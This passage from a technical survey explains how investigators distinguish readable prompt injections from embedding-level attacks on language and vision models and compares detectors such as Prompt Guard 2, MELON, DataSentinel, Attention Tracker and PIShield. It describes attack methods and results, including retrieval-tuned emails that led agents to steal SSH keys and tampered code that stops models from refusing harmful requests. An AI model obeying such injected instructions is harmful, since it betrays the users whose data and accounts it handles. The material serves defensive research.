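This test can mislead because models treat text and pictures of text differently. Liu and colleagues tested the same commands in three forms on 89 documents. Qwen3-VL-8B followed 71% of them as original text, 42% as transcripts with recognition errors, and 1% as page images. A transcript can therefore cause behaviour that the image would not, and an investigator could wrongly blame words that the model had ignored in the image. The investigator can check this by painting over the words in the image and running it again.

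It is also a mistake to conclude that noise was responsible just because a transcript of the image fails as an attack. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated version of the agent OpenClaw, which surrounds outside messages with warnings not to obey them. When the agent ran on GPT-5.5, text alone never made it carry out the attacker's tool call, but text combined with a readable instruction in an image succeeded in 90% of cases. The two attacks were worded differently, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that an instruction can work as a picture and fail as text.

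### Reword the text or re-encode the file

Rewording changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. An instruction that works through its meaning should still work after at least some rewordings, while a string of tuned tokens should lose most of its effect.

One failed paraphrase proves little, because readable instructions can also depend heavily on their wording. In *Repeat-After-Me*, a language model refined the words on an image by repeatedly testing them on the target. A basic version of the attack without this refinement produced the exact tool call in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5, while the full attack reached 47% on both. Style also mattered greatly in the role-confusion experiments. The investigator should therefore try several rewordings, including some that keep the original style.

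For an image, the equivalent is to compress the file or alter it in some other way that leaves any words legible. Compression cut the success of tuned noise to single digits in the two image studies described earlier. Readable lettering is much less sensitive to small changes. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, turned 1,000 harmful prompts into images and asked four models to follow the instructions in them:

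| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Random noise changed every success rate by less than two percentage points. Heavy blur made a large difference, presumably because the models could no longer read the words. An investigator who blurs or shrinks an image too much would therefore stop both kinds of attack and be unable to tell them apart. But *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SceneTAP, whose words still worked after someone printed the image and photographed it again.

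An effect that survives compression could still come from tuned noise, because an attacker can tune a perturbation to withstand compression. Typing the same words onto a different picture is a better test, since none of the original pixels remain. Chen, Tsai and colleagues did this with their refined instructions and also changed the user's question. The success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the effect remained, so the words must have caused most of it.

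### Rebuild the context with a fresh cache

The last test matters when the suspect input has already left the conversation, or when nothing in the visible context explains the behaviour. The operator reruns the exact context that was still available to the model, with all cache reuse switched off. If the behaviour continues with the old cache but disappears with a fresh one, the influence came from the old cache.

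Only the cache should differ between the two runs. If the operator also deletes an image, an ordinary perturbed image would stop working too, so the result would not show whether the cache was responsible. If the image was no longer visible, the fresh run must leave it out. In Dobre and colleagues' test on Gemma-4-12B, the tuned image never produced the attacker's answer when they masked it from the first turn onwards.

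A search for one exact phrase can miss an effect that has changed but is still present. Dobre and colleagues found that in long conversations the model sometimes recommended a different political party from the one the attacker had chosen. If the behaviour continues with a fresh cache, readable text left in the conversation may be the cause. Users of a hosted service usually can't run this test, because only the operator controls the cache.

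### Four worked cases

The table gives the results that the evidence would lead an investigator to expect. In the last column, the suspect input is still in the context:

| Case | Instruction in the transcript? | Does the transcript work? | Does the effect survive rewording or re-encoding? | Does it vanish with a fresh cache? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a PDF | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
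| Faint lettering in an image | Yes, if the reader finds it | Often | Usually, if the words stay legible | No |
| Noise-perturbed image | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Readable instruction with tuned tokens | Yes | Yes, if copied exactly | Often weaker | No |

**Hidden text in a PDF.** When an application extracts the text of a PDF, the model already receives a transcript, so replacing the file with a transcript reveals little. Deleting the suspicious passage is more informative. Liu and colleagues did something similar inside Qwen3-VL-8B by blocking all attention to a planted text command. This reduced the model's compliance from 91% to zero for commands to add a marker, and from 83% to zero for commands to change the format. Blocking the same number of other positions had almost no effect. If deleting the passage stops the behaviour and restoring it brings the behaviour back, the case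 is a prompt injection.

**Faint lettering in an image.** This is prompt injection, but it is easy to mistake for an embedding-level attack because the change to the pixels can be just as small. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, added faint words to 500 photographs of cats and dogs and asked LLaVA-NeXT-72B to choose the breed from four options. The words told the model to give a particular wrong answer. No colour value changed by more than 8/255, a common limit for tuned noise, yet the model gave the attacker's answer for 37.6% of the pictures.

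Zhu also tested noise with the same budget, tuned on a smaller model or on the vision encoder that the two models share. This noise produced the attacker's answer in at most 7.8% of cases. Without any attack, the model was wrong 9% of the time, so about 3% of its answers would match the attacker's choice by chance if the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The comparison shows that the perturbation budget can't identify the attack. It doesn't show that lettering is generally stronger than noise, because Zhu did not tune noise on the large model itself, given the computing required.

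The model's size also matters. In a preliminary test with clearly visible words, the smaller models could read the text but didn't follow it. So if the target is a small model, the picture may contain faint lettering that didn't cause the model's behavior.

To test whether the words in an image cause the attack, the investigator should paint over them in the image file and run the model again. Blocking only the part of the model's input where the words appear isn't enough, because the vision encoder may have already spread the command to the input for other parts of the image. When Liu and colleagues blocked only the words' positions in page images, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 53% to 47% for adding a marker and from 79% to 76% for changing the format. Blocking the whole page brought both rates to zero.

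**Noise-perturbed image.** *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) tuned images to act like soft prompts. The model still answered questions about the picture, but with a style or slant the attacker had chosen, such as a positive reading of a share-price chart. Lettering in the image can't explain the effect, because the three open-weight models tested failed to recognise even black words on a white background.

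Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tuned images that made LLaVA answer in Spanish or French, although it didn't follow the equivalent request in text. They call their method a stronger form of prompt injection, but it is an embedding-level attack under the definition used here.

For other goals, a written instruction worked about as well as the image. So if an investigator guesses the attacker's aim, types it as an instruction and sees the same behaviour, that doesn't show that the image contained an instruction.

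Noise is a more plausible explanation for some target models than for others. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested three noise attacks tuned on other models against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The noise attacks produced the attacker's tool call in 0% to 10% of cases, while readable words in an image did so in at least 47%. The higher figure is for a well-prepared attacker who knew the user's question and could query the target repeatedly. Still, if a closed commercial model makes a strange tool call after reading an image, the investigator should search carefully for text in it before blaming noise.

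Some payloads, such as ASTRA's, combine a readable instruction with tuned tokens that look like gibberish. They count as prompt injection, but it helps to know how much the tokens contribute. The investigator can test the instruction alone, the tokens alone, and the two together. If the instruction works as well alone as with the tokens, the tokens are unimportant in this case. If only the combination works, a defence that handles ordinary instructions may still fail against it.

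Turning the whole passage into an image is a less reliable way to find out. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested 229 prompts containing tokens tuned with GCG. On GPT-4o, their success rate fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images. The success rate of 62 prompts from GPTFuzz, a method that produces readable prompts, also fell, from 50% to 0%. GPT-4o was generally less willing to follow text in images, so the GCG prompts' lower success rate can't be attributed to the tuned tokens. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the success rate of the GCG prompts hardly changed (71.6% as text and 72.9% as images).

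### Three misleading names

**A poisoned document in a vector database.** A vector database stores an embedding for each passage so that a search system can find passages close in meaning to a user's question. Prompt Security's *When AI Trusts the Wrong Data* (2025), a vendor blog post, calls an attack through such a database "embedding-level prompt injection". In its demonstration, a text file contained an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the model followed it.

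The embedding only helped the system find the file. The system then gave the file's text to the model, which followed the written instruction. This is an ordinary indirect prompt injection, and anyone who reads the retrieved passage can see it. The post's claim that the attack works without touching a prompt is also misleading, because retrieved text becomes part of the prompt. The name would fit better if the system fed stored vectors directly into the model, as in the unusual design that Fort describes.

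**Text tuned for retrieval.** A document in a large collection can influence the model only if the search system selects it. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, split the malicious text into two parts, a short string of tuned tokens that gets the document selected and a readable instruction that the model then follows. Many search systems compare the embedding q of the user's question with the embedding d of each document by their cosine similarity:

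sim(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the experiments, the search system returned the five highest-scoring documents. The tuned tokens raised the scores of one set of malicious texts from as low as −0.1 to as high as 0.76. A score of 0.76 would put a text in the top five if the fifth-best harmless document scored 0.64, the average in one collection of medical texts, but not if it scored 0.82.

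The malicious text never reached the top five in any of 11 collections without the tuned tokens, but adding 5 to 10 of them almost always put it there in seven of the collections. In a test of several cooperating GPT-4o agents, a single email led to the theft of SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in more than 80% of attempts.

The tuned tokens act on the embedding model used for search, while the readable instruction acts on the language model that writes the answer. For the language model, this is a prompt injection. But a paraphrase test on the whole system could make it seem otherwise, because if rewording the tuned part stops the search from selecting the document, the attack fails even though the instruction is intact. The investigator should therefore check separately whether the search selects the document and whether the language model obeys the instruction when given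 the passage directly.

**Embeddings altered by tampered code.** *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes embeddings through code rather than through anything the model reads. The attacker publishes a copy of an open-weight model with extra code in its files. When a user makes a harmful request on the attacker's list, the code alters the embeddings of certain words before the first layer processes them, and the model answers instead of refusing. The average success rate on six models was 96.43%.

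If an attacker tampers with the software that runs the model, the user's text and the model's weights stay the same, so a transcript contains nothing suspicious and a comparison of the weights finds no change. Starting with a fresh cache doesn't help, because the same code runs again. An investigator can test for this attack by giving the same input to a clean copy of the model that runs on software from a trusted source. If only the suspect copy misbehaves, the problem is in the software supply chain. The remedy is to replace the tampered files, because filtering web pages, documents or images would not remove the problem.

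## Detect injected instructions from text and behaviour

An agent that reads thousands of documents a day needs automatic checks that run before it acts, since an investigator can spend hours on one suspicious file. The checks in this section use only the text or what the agent does in response, so they also work with commercial models whose internal values are secret.

### The same words can be a request or an attack

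"Please forward the latest invoice to Sam" is an ordinary request when the user types it, but a prompt injection when it appears in a stranger's email and the assistant obeys it. A detector that reads only the sentence can't tell these cases apart because its input is the same in both. If a fraction q of the sentence's appearances are attacks, the detector will misclassify at least min(q, 1 − q) of those appearances on average, regardless of its training.

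Detection depends on what the user asked for as well as where the sentence came from. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The bill contains an instruction to transfer money to a certain account, and the user wants the agent to follow it. The same instruction would be an attack in a document that the user only wanted summarised.

Suspicious words are also weak evidence of an injection. NotInject is a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. A detector that never flagged anything would do equally well on this test, so the result is useful only alongside the share of attacks the model catches.

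### Trained text classifiers

A text classifier estimates the probability that a passage is an attack, and the software blocks the passage if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a widely tested example that is small enough to run on the developer's own hardware. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 took an average of 44 milliseconds per input.

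Lan and colleagues tested the detector on 41,981 attacks and 5,630 harmless inputs, many of them chosen to be difficult. It had an AUROC of 0.757. At its default threshold, it flagged a larger share of the harmless inputs (10%) than of the attacks (6.8%). At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught 1.2% of the attacks, hardly better than chance.

The same classifier scored better in other tests. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used about 105,000 samples from 18 datasets and found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections with 0.4% false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93. The choice of data probably explains much of the difference. In Lan and colleagues' test, one benchmark supplied 86% of the attacks and another supplied 97% of the harmless inputs, so the result depends heavily on those two benchmarks.

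Fomin's comparison included two other public classifiers. ProtectAI's caught only 8% of indirect injections, with 4.2% false alarms. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs.

Training a classifier on more relevant examples can create new errors. After further training in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Prompt Guard 2 caught more of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, but its false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. On text from other sources, the rate stayed at or below 3%. The classifier may have learned to treat Wikipedia's style as a sign of an attack.

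Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several types of detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* and found that none was best in every setting. A simple model based on word use remained competitive on harmless prompts with suspicious wording. A published score is therefore a weak basis for choosing a detector, and developers should test candidates on their own documents.

### Classifiers over text embeddings

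Another approach turns each passage into a single vector with one call to an embedding model and trains an ordinary classifier on the vectors. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, tried this on 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.764, while four public text classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on the same data. The test covered only direct injections, which the user types.

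They also report a precision of 0.867 (the share of alerts that are real) and a recall of 0.870 (the share of attacks caught). These figures can't both be for attacks alone. With 23.5% malicious prompts, they would imply a false alarm rate of about 4%, and any detector that catches 87% of attacks at that rate has an AUROC of at least 0.83, higher than the one reported. The figures are consistent if the precision and recall are averages over attacks and harmless prompts, and the AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no decisions. In that case, the classifier caught only about 56% of attacks.

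*On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (Mashaido and Das, 2026) examines how classifiers represent obfuscated prompts, in which an attacker has altered characters to disguise an instruction. Mashaido and Das generated 10,000 examples each of clean sentences, sentences preceded by an instruction, sentences followed by one, and obfuscated prompts. Three small classifiers sorted the examples with 99.3% to 99.4% accuracy.

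Mashaido and Das then examined the vectors φ that one classifier, DistilBERT, computes in its last layer. They measured the smallest distance between any clean prompt c and any obfuscated prompt o:

δ = min ‖φ(c) − φ(o)‖

The average distance between clean and obfuscated prompts was 24.34, but the smallest was 1.02. Clean prompts were 1.71 apart on average, so at least one obfuscated prompt was closer to a clean prompt than clean prompts usually are to each other.

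Mashaido and Das conclude that high accuracy hides a weakness, but their figures are also consistent with a less worrying explanation. The average of 24.34 and standard deviation of 4.51 would be expected if about 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay among the clean ones and the rest were about 25 away. If all the classifier's errors were on obfuscated prompts, its overall error rate of 0.7% would mean it got 2.8% of them wrong. The prompts that moved close to clean ones may therefore be largely the ones it misclassified, which the accuracy figure already counts as errors. Mashaido and Das say the predictions stayed correct, but they give no separate results for the closest prompts. They also built the sentences from templates and didn't test whether a language model would obey the disguised instructions.

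### Asking a second model

A developer can ask a general language model whether a passage contains an injection instead of training a classifier. Lan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 this way. Its AUROC of 0.897 was the highest in their comparison, and at the default threshold it missed 17% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless inputs. But at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless inputs, it caught just 8.4% of attacks. It took 3.9 seconds per input, including network time, so checking a million documents one after another would take 45 days, compared with about 12 hours for Prompt Guard 2.

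A judge's results can depend heavily on the question it is given. Fomin tried four versions of the question with a Llama model. One caught 11% of indirect injections with a false alarm rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a rate of 18.9%. The latter also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from one benchmark, which would make it useless in an email assistant.

A judge can take the user's request into account if the developer supplies it, unlike a classifier that reads only the document. But the judge has to read the hostile text and may follow it, as Qwen3-VL-8B did in the transcription test described earlier.

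Known-answer detection takes advantage of this susceptibility. The defender asks a detection model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to return the string, something in the document has probably distracted it. In *DataSentinel* (2025), the rule is

flag x if k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where x is the document, s is the defender's instruction, k is the secret string and g is the detection model. The symbol ‖ means that the instruction and document go into the same prompt. The check costs one extra model call per document.

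An ordinary model often gives the wrong result in this check, so DataSentinel uses one trained to be especially easy to distract. DataSentinel achieved near-perfect accuracy against existing attacks. But in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found a structural weakness that let an adaptive attack reduce its detection rate to as little as 1.5%.

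### Running the step again without the user's request

MELON detects injections by their effect on an agent's actions. If an injection has taken over, the agent's next action depends mostly on the retrieved data and hardly at all on the user's request:

P(action | request, data) ≈ P(action | data)

To test this, MELON runs each step a second time with the user's request masked and replaced by a neutral task, which is to summarise the retrieved content and carry out any instructions in it. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a bill, but the agent is about to send money to a stranger's account. If the agent also tries to send money to that account in the masked run, the instruction to do so probably came from the bill, and MELON stops the agent before it pays.

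MELON converts each tool call into a short description, embeds the descriptions and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. It ignores details that may vary between runs, so for emails it compares the recipients but not the body. It also stores calls from earlier masked runs, because the original run may do part of the user's task before starting the injected one.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with 97 harmless tasks and 629 attack cases, each in four styles. The results for an agent running on GPT-4o were as follows:

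| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.06% | – | 80.41% | 69.08% |
| ProtectAI's text classifier | 2.58% | 61.86% | 38.14% | 21.34% |
| GPT-4o as a second model | 1.27% | 0% | 81.44% | 20.83% |
| MELON | 0.24% | 9.28% | 68.04% | 58.78% |

MELON allowed the fewest attacks, but the second model interfered less with harmless work. The second model stopped the agent whenever it found an injection, even one the agent would have ignored, whereas MELON intervened only when the agent was about to act on the injection. On these figures, an agent with MELON would complete more tasks only if attackers targeted more than about 26% of them. The second model raised no false alarms on 97 harmless tasks, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Judges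 also did much worse on the harder inputs used by Lan and colleagues and by Fomin.

In all nine of MELON's false alarms, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from elsewhere, such as paying a bill or completing a to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are genuine security risks rather than errors. The risk is real, but a user who wants a bill paid would still see the alarm as a failure. Asking the user for confirmation would suit such cases better than ending the task.

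MELON roughly doubles the cost of model calls, although the two runs can happen in parallel. It compares only tool calls, and about three quarters of the 66 successful attacks it missed worked through the text of the answer instead. It therefore offers little protection to an assistant that only writes summaries.

The proof behind the "provable" defence in the paper's title covers an extended version that averages over n different masking prompts. With an average similarity of 0.3 for harmless actions, a threshold of 0.5 and n = 100, the formula limits the false-alarm rate to e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. This assumes the masked runs make independent errors, which is doubtful because they use the same model and data. The experiments used a single masked run, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results.

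Two later methods look more closely at what caused an action. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if the retrieved data could supply facts but not direct the agent. This could help with the bill, where the user has authorised the payment and the document supplies the account number. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one part of the input at a time and measures how the probability of the action changes. If a transfer has a probability of 90%, and removing an email lowers this to 1% while removing the user's request leaves it unchanged, the email is probably causing the transfer. CausalArmor activates its defence only when it finds this pattern, which avoids interrupting every step.

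### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company scans one million documents and 0.1% of them contain an injection, which is close to the estimate of 7 in 10,000 for hidden instructions in resumes. A detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag 950 of the 1,000 injected documents and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 alerts are real, and 50 injections get through.

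In general, the share of alerts that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of documents with an injection, s is the share of attacks caught and f is the false alarm rate. The same detector looks far better in a test with more attacks:

| Share of documents with an injection | Real alerts per million documents | False alerts per million documents | Share of alerts that are real |
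|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2%, as in Lan and colleagues' test | 837,900 | 1,180 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) uses one injected document for every nine clean ones, close to the middle row, and describes this mix as mirroring deployment. That ratio is reasonable for a search that an attacker has successfully targeted. But most searches probably return no injected documents, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem across all of a system's traffic.

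If 0.1% of documents contain injections, the detector in the example would need a false alarm rate of about 0.095%, a tenth of its current rate, for half its alerts to be correct. Real detectors also catch fewer attacks than the one in the example. By Fomin's figures, Prompt Guard 2 would raise 373 correct alerts and 3,996 false ones on the million documents, and would miss 627 injections.

False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads 20 clean documents and each has a 1% chance of setting off the detector, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

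A second check can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same error rates but independent errors checked all 10,940 alerts, about 900 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so 90% would be real. Attacks that the first detector missed would still get through. Lan and colleagues tried sending GPT-5.5 only the cases where Prompt Guard 2 was uncertain, but Prompt Guard 2 was often confident when it was wrong. On average, it gave the attacks it missed about a 1% probability of being attacks. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the combined system had to send 92% of inputs to GPT-5.5, and it still flagged 41% of harmless inputs.

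### Which methods could catch an embedding-level attack

Classifiers over text or text embeddings can examine an attack made of tuned characters, because it reaches them as text, but they cannot examine a perturbed photograph or an altered key-value cache. Ayub and Majumdar describe an older check that measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. This check may flag gibberish but is unlikely to flag a fluent sentence.

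A second model that accepts images would find no instruction in the photograph either, although the noise might change its answer. Known-answer detection could in principle catch that change, but its published tests used text.

Behavioural comparison is more promising because it doesn't depend on the form of the payload. If a perturbed image makes an agent send an email whatever the user asks, the masked run should produce the same email and MELON should raise an alarm. This inference is untested. Zhu and colleagues left image attacks out of their evaluation because the ones they considered succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-4o.

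The comparison would probably miss some embedding-level attacks. An image tuned for one request may have no effect once MELON replaces that request with the neutral task. An attack stored in the cache would also disappear from the masked run if that run recomputes the cache, so the two runs would differ and the agent's action would look legitimate. An image that changes only the wording of an answer would leave no tool call to compare.

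## Detect injected instructions from attention and activations

Text classifiers and behavioural checks work without access to the model's internal values, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can examine those values too. The model processes the whole input in one pass, called the prefill, before it generates its first output token. A detector that uses values from the prefill can therefore raise an alarm before the model answers or calls a tool. Some detectors measure attention, and others apply a probe to the activations. These detectors have mostly been tested on injected text, and those tests don't show whether they also respond to perturbed images or altered caches.

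### The distraction effect and the focus score

Hung and colleagues' *Attention Tracker* checks the model's attention, just before it writes its first token, for the distraction effect mentioned earlier. On Llama-3 8B, attack types that succeeded more often also left less attention on the original instruction.

Most heads show no clear shift, so the first step is to find those that do. Hung and colleagues gave each model 30 harmless sentences, and then the same sentences with a simple injection added. They measured how much attention each head gave the instruction and kept the head if

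μ(clean) − kσ(clean) > μ(injected) + kσ(injected)

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and k is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 for clean sentences and 0.20 for injected ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.36, so the head stays. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the two sides would be 0.36 and 0.44, and the head would drop out. On Llama-3 8B, the rule kept 0.3% of the heads, or about three of 1,024. With those heads, the detector had an AUROC of 0.986 on one test set, compared with 0.821 when it used every head.

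The second step is to calculate a focus score for each selected head:

F = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A(I) is the head's total attention to the instruction, and A(D) is its total attention to the data. The detector averages F over the selected heads and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. The original paper's formula uses A(I) alone, but *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) notes that the published code uses the ratio.

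Suppose the selected heads give 0.30 of their attention to the instruction and 0.20 to a short harmless document, with the rest going to formatting tokens. The focus score is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. An injection in the document changes the two values to 0.10 and 0.40, so the score falls to 0.2. A threshold of 0.4 separates the two cases. But if the agent reads a long harmless tool result, the values might be 0.05 and 0.45, for a score of 0.1, which would trigger a false alarm. Lowering the threshold enough to prevent this would also miss the attack, because the tool result scores lower than the attack does.

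A longer document can by itself reduce the instruction's share of a head's attention. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens with attention scores of 2, and every document token has a score of 0. Softmax exponentiates these scores, giving 7.39 and 1. With 100 document tokens, the instruction's share is 147.8 / 247.8, or 0.60. With 2,000 document tokens, it is 147.8 / 2,147.8, or 0.07, even though each instruction token still matches the head's query better than any document token does.

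Hung and colleagues tested longer inputs on Llama-3 and concluded that length had little effect, but later results contradict this. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Attention Tracker raised no false alarms on four sets of short texts but wrongly flagged 98% and 99% of the harmless inputs in two sets of long documents.

In the original evaluation, AUROCs ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 across two test sets and five models with up to 9 billion parameters. But one of the test sets, from the company deepset, contains no instructions for the model to carry out, so Hung and colleagues paired every input with the same made-up instruction. The results are weak evidence of how well detection would work for agents, which work on varied tasks and read long, structured tool results.

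### Attention in agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on such agents, using the same five models. They first corrected an error in the published code, which miscounted tokens and misplaced the boundary between instruction and data. When they chose heads using synthetic sentences, as in the original method, the average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset's data but 0.57 on AgentDojo. Gemma 2 reached 0.83 on AgentDojo, while the other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.59, close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

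They then developed a replacement, AttnDA, which uses every head and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. Apart from a small stabilising term, the weight is

w = (μ(injected) − μ(clean)) / (σ²(clean) + σ²(injected))

where μ and σ² are the average and variance of the head's focus score. The detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results, and a higher total is more suspicious.

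Suppose an injection lowers one head's focus score from 0.6 to 0.2, and the two variances add up to 0.02. The head's weight is −0.4 / 0.02, or −20. In another head, the injection raises the score from 0.3 to 0.4, and the variances add up to 0.01, so its weight is 10. The weighted total is −12 + 3 = −9 for the clean input and −4 + 4 = 0 for the injected one.

Attention Tracker selects only heads that lose focus on the instruction, so it would exclude a head whose score rises. This seems to matter in AgentDojo, where 42% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B gained focus under attack and held 27% of the total squared weight. On the other datasets, such heads held at most 3.6%.

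The table gives average AUROCs over the five models. InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject are collections of attacks on agents with tools and on an email assistant:

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, trained on same dataset | AttnDA, trained on same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
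| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

AttnDA's big gain on AgentDojo requires training examples from AgentDojo. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other three datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was at most 0.65. Its average AUROC over all 12 combinations of different training and test datasets was 0.79, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker. It was slightly worse than Attention Tracker on deepset and LLMail-Inject in both settings in the table.

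The AgentDojo result is also uncertain, because memory limits restricted the test to 51 samples. Resampling the test data gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for AttnDA's 0.94, which leaves out the uncertainty from training on so few examples. InjecAgent has only 16 harmless samples. Still, the gap between 0.62 and 0.94 is large enough to suggest that operators should train an attention-based detector on labelled transcripts from their own agents, or at least test it on them.

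### What activation probes learn to predict

An activation probe can draw on much more information than a few attention totals, but its score depends on the labels it learned from. Zou and colleagues trained PIShield's probe to predict whether a document contains an instruction. They run the document through a model without the user's request, take the residual stream h at the last token of one layer, and calculate

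P(instruction) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

They fit w and b on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 passages with inserted instructions. They tried every layer and kept the one that worked best on held-out data. The method worked on instruction-tuned models, but no layer gave good results in a version of Llama-3.1 8B without instruction tuning.

On average, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless inputs and missed 1.4% of attacks. It took 33 milliseconds per input, while DataSentinel took 753. If 0.1% of documents contained injections, as in the earlier example, these error rates would produce 986 real alerts and 4,995 false ones per million documents. About 16% of alerts would be real, compared with 9% for the earlier hypothetical detector, but a company would still need a second check. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that PIShield may flag harmless instructions that belong in a document.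 A recipe or an installation guide could therefore cause false alarms.

Task-drift detection takes the user's request into account. As Kawasaki and Lee describe it, the method records the model's activations before and after it processes the external data and trains a classifier on the difference:

Δ = h(after data) − h(before data)

Task-drift detection relies on an injection pulling the model away from the user's task in a recognisable direction. An injection on the same topic as the task may cause too little drift to detect. Zou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to answer the user's question incorrectly. In their tests, the task-drift detector missed 3% of attacks from the dataset its developers published, but an average of 32% across eight datasets. It also flagged 71% and 86% of the harmless inputs in the two sets of long documents.

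An exposure probe predicts whether an agent has just read an injection, regardless of what the agent does next. Dong and colleagues trained such probes on activations from immediately before the agent responds to a tool result. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports that on Qwen3-8B, the exposure probes had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed reached 0.825 to 0.891. Apparently it's easier to tell from the activations whether the model has encountered an injection than whether it will obey.

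### Presence, recognition and control

Suppose an assistant has to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's files. A detector could test whether the email contains an injection, whether the model's activations represent the instruction as suspicious, or whether the assistant forwards the files. These don't always go together, as the earlier evidence on noticing and obeying showed, so a detector for one may be a poor detector for another.

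Gupta and Tembey tested this in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* by adapting five methods to the same prompts. The methods were Attention Tracker, PIShield, the exposure probe, the role probe and the Jacobian lens (J-lens), an Anthropic method that translates activations into words the model could be about to use. The J-lens doesn't detect injections by itself, so Gupta and Tembey trained a probe on its readings for concepts such as "fake" and "fraud". This probe also uses the first 20 tokens of the answer, so it can't be used to stop the answer before it begins.

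They gave each model 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls in the same format, with the user's task and the external content under separate labels. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially followed the planted instruction, which happened 800 times on Qwen3.6-35B and 569 times on Gemma-4-26B. Some of the Qwen results appeared earlier. The table gives the AUROCs of all five methods for telling each group of attacks from the controls:

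| Method | What Gupta and Tembey fitted it to distinguish | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Sentences with and without a simple injection | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Tool results with and without an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Message roles | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
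| PIShield | Clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Clean and injected prompts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

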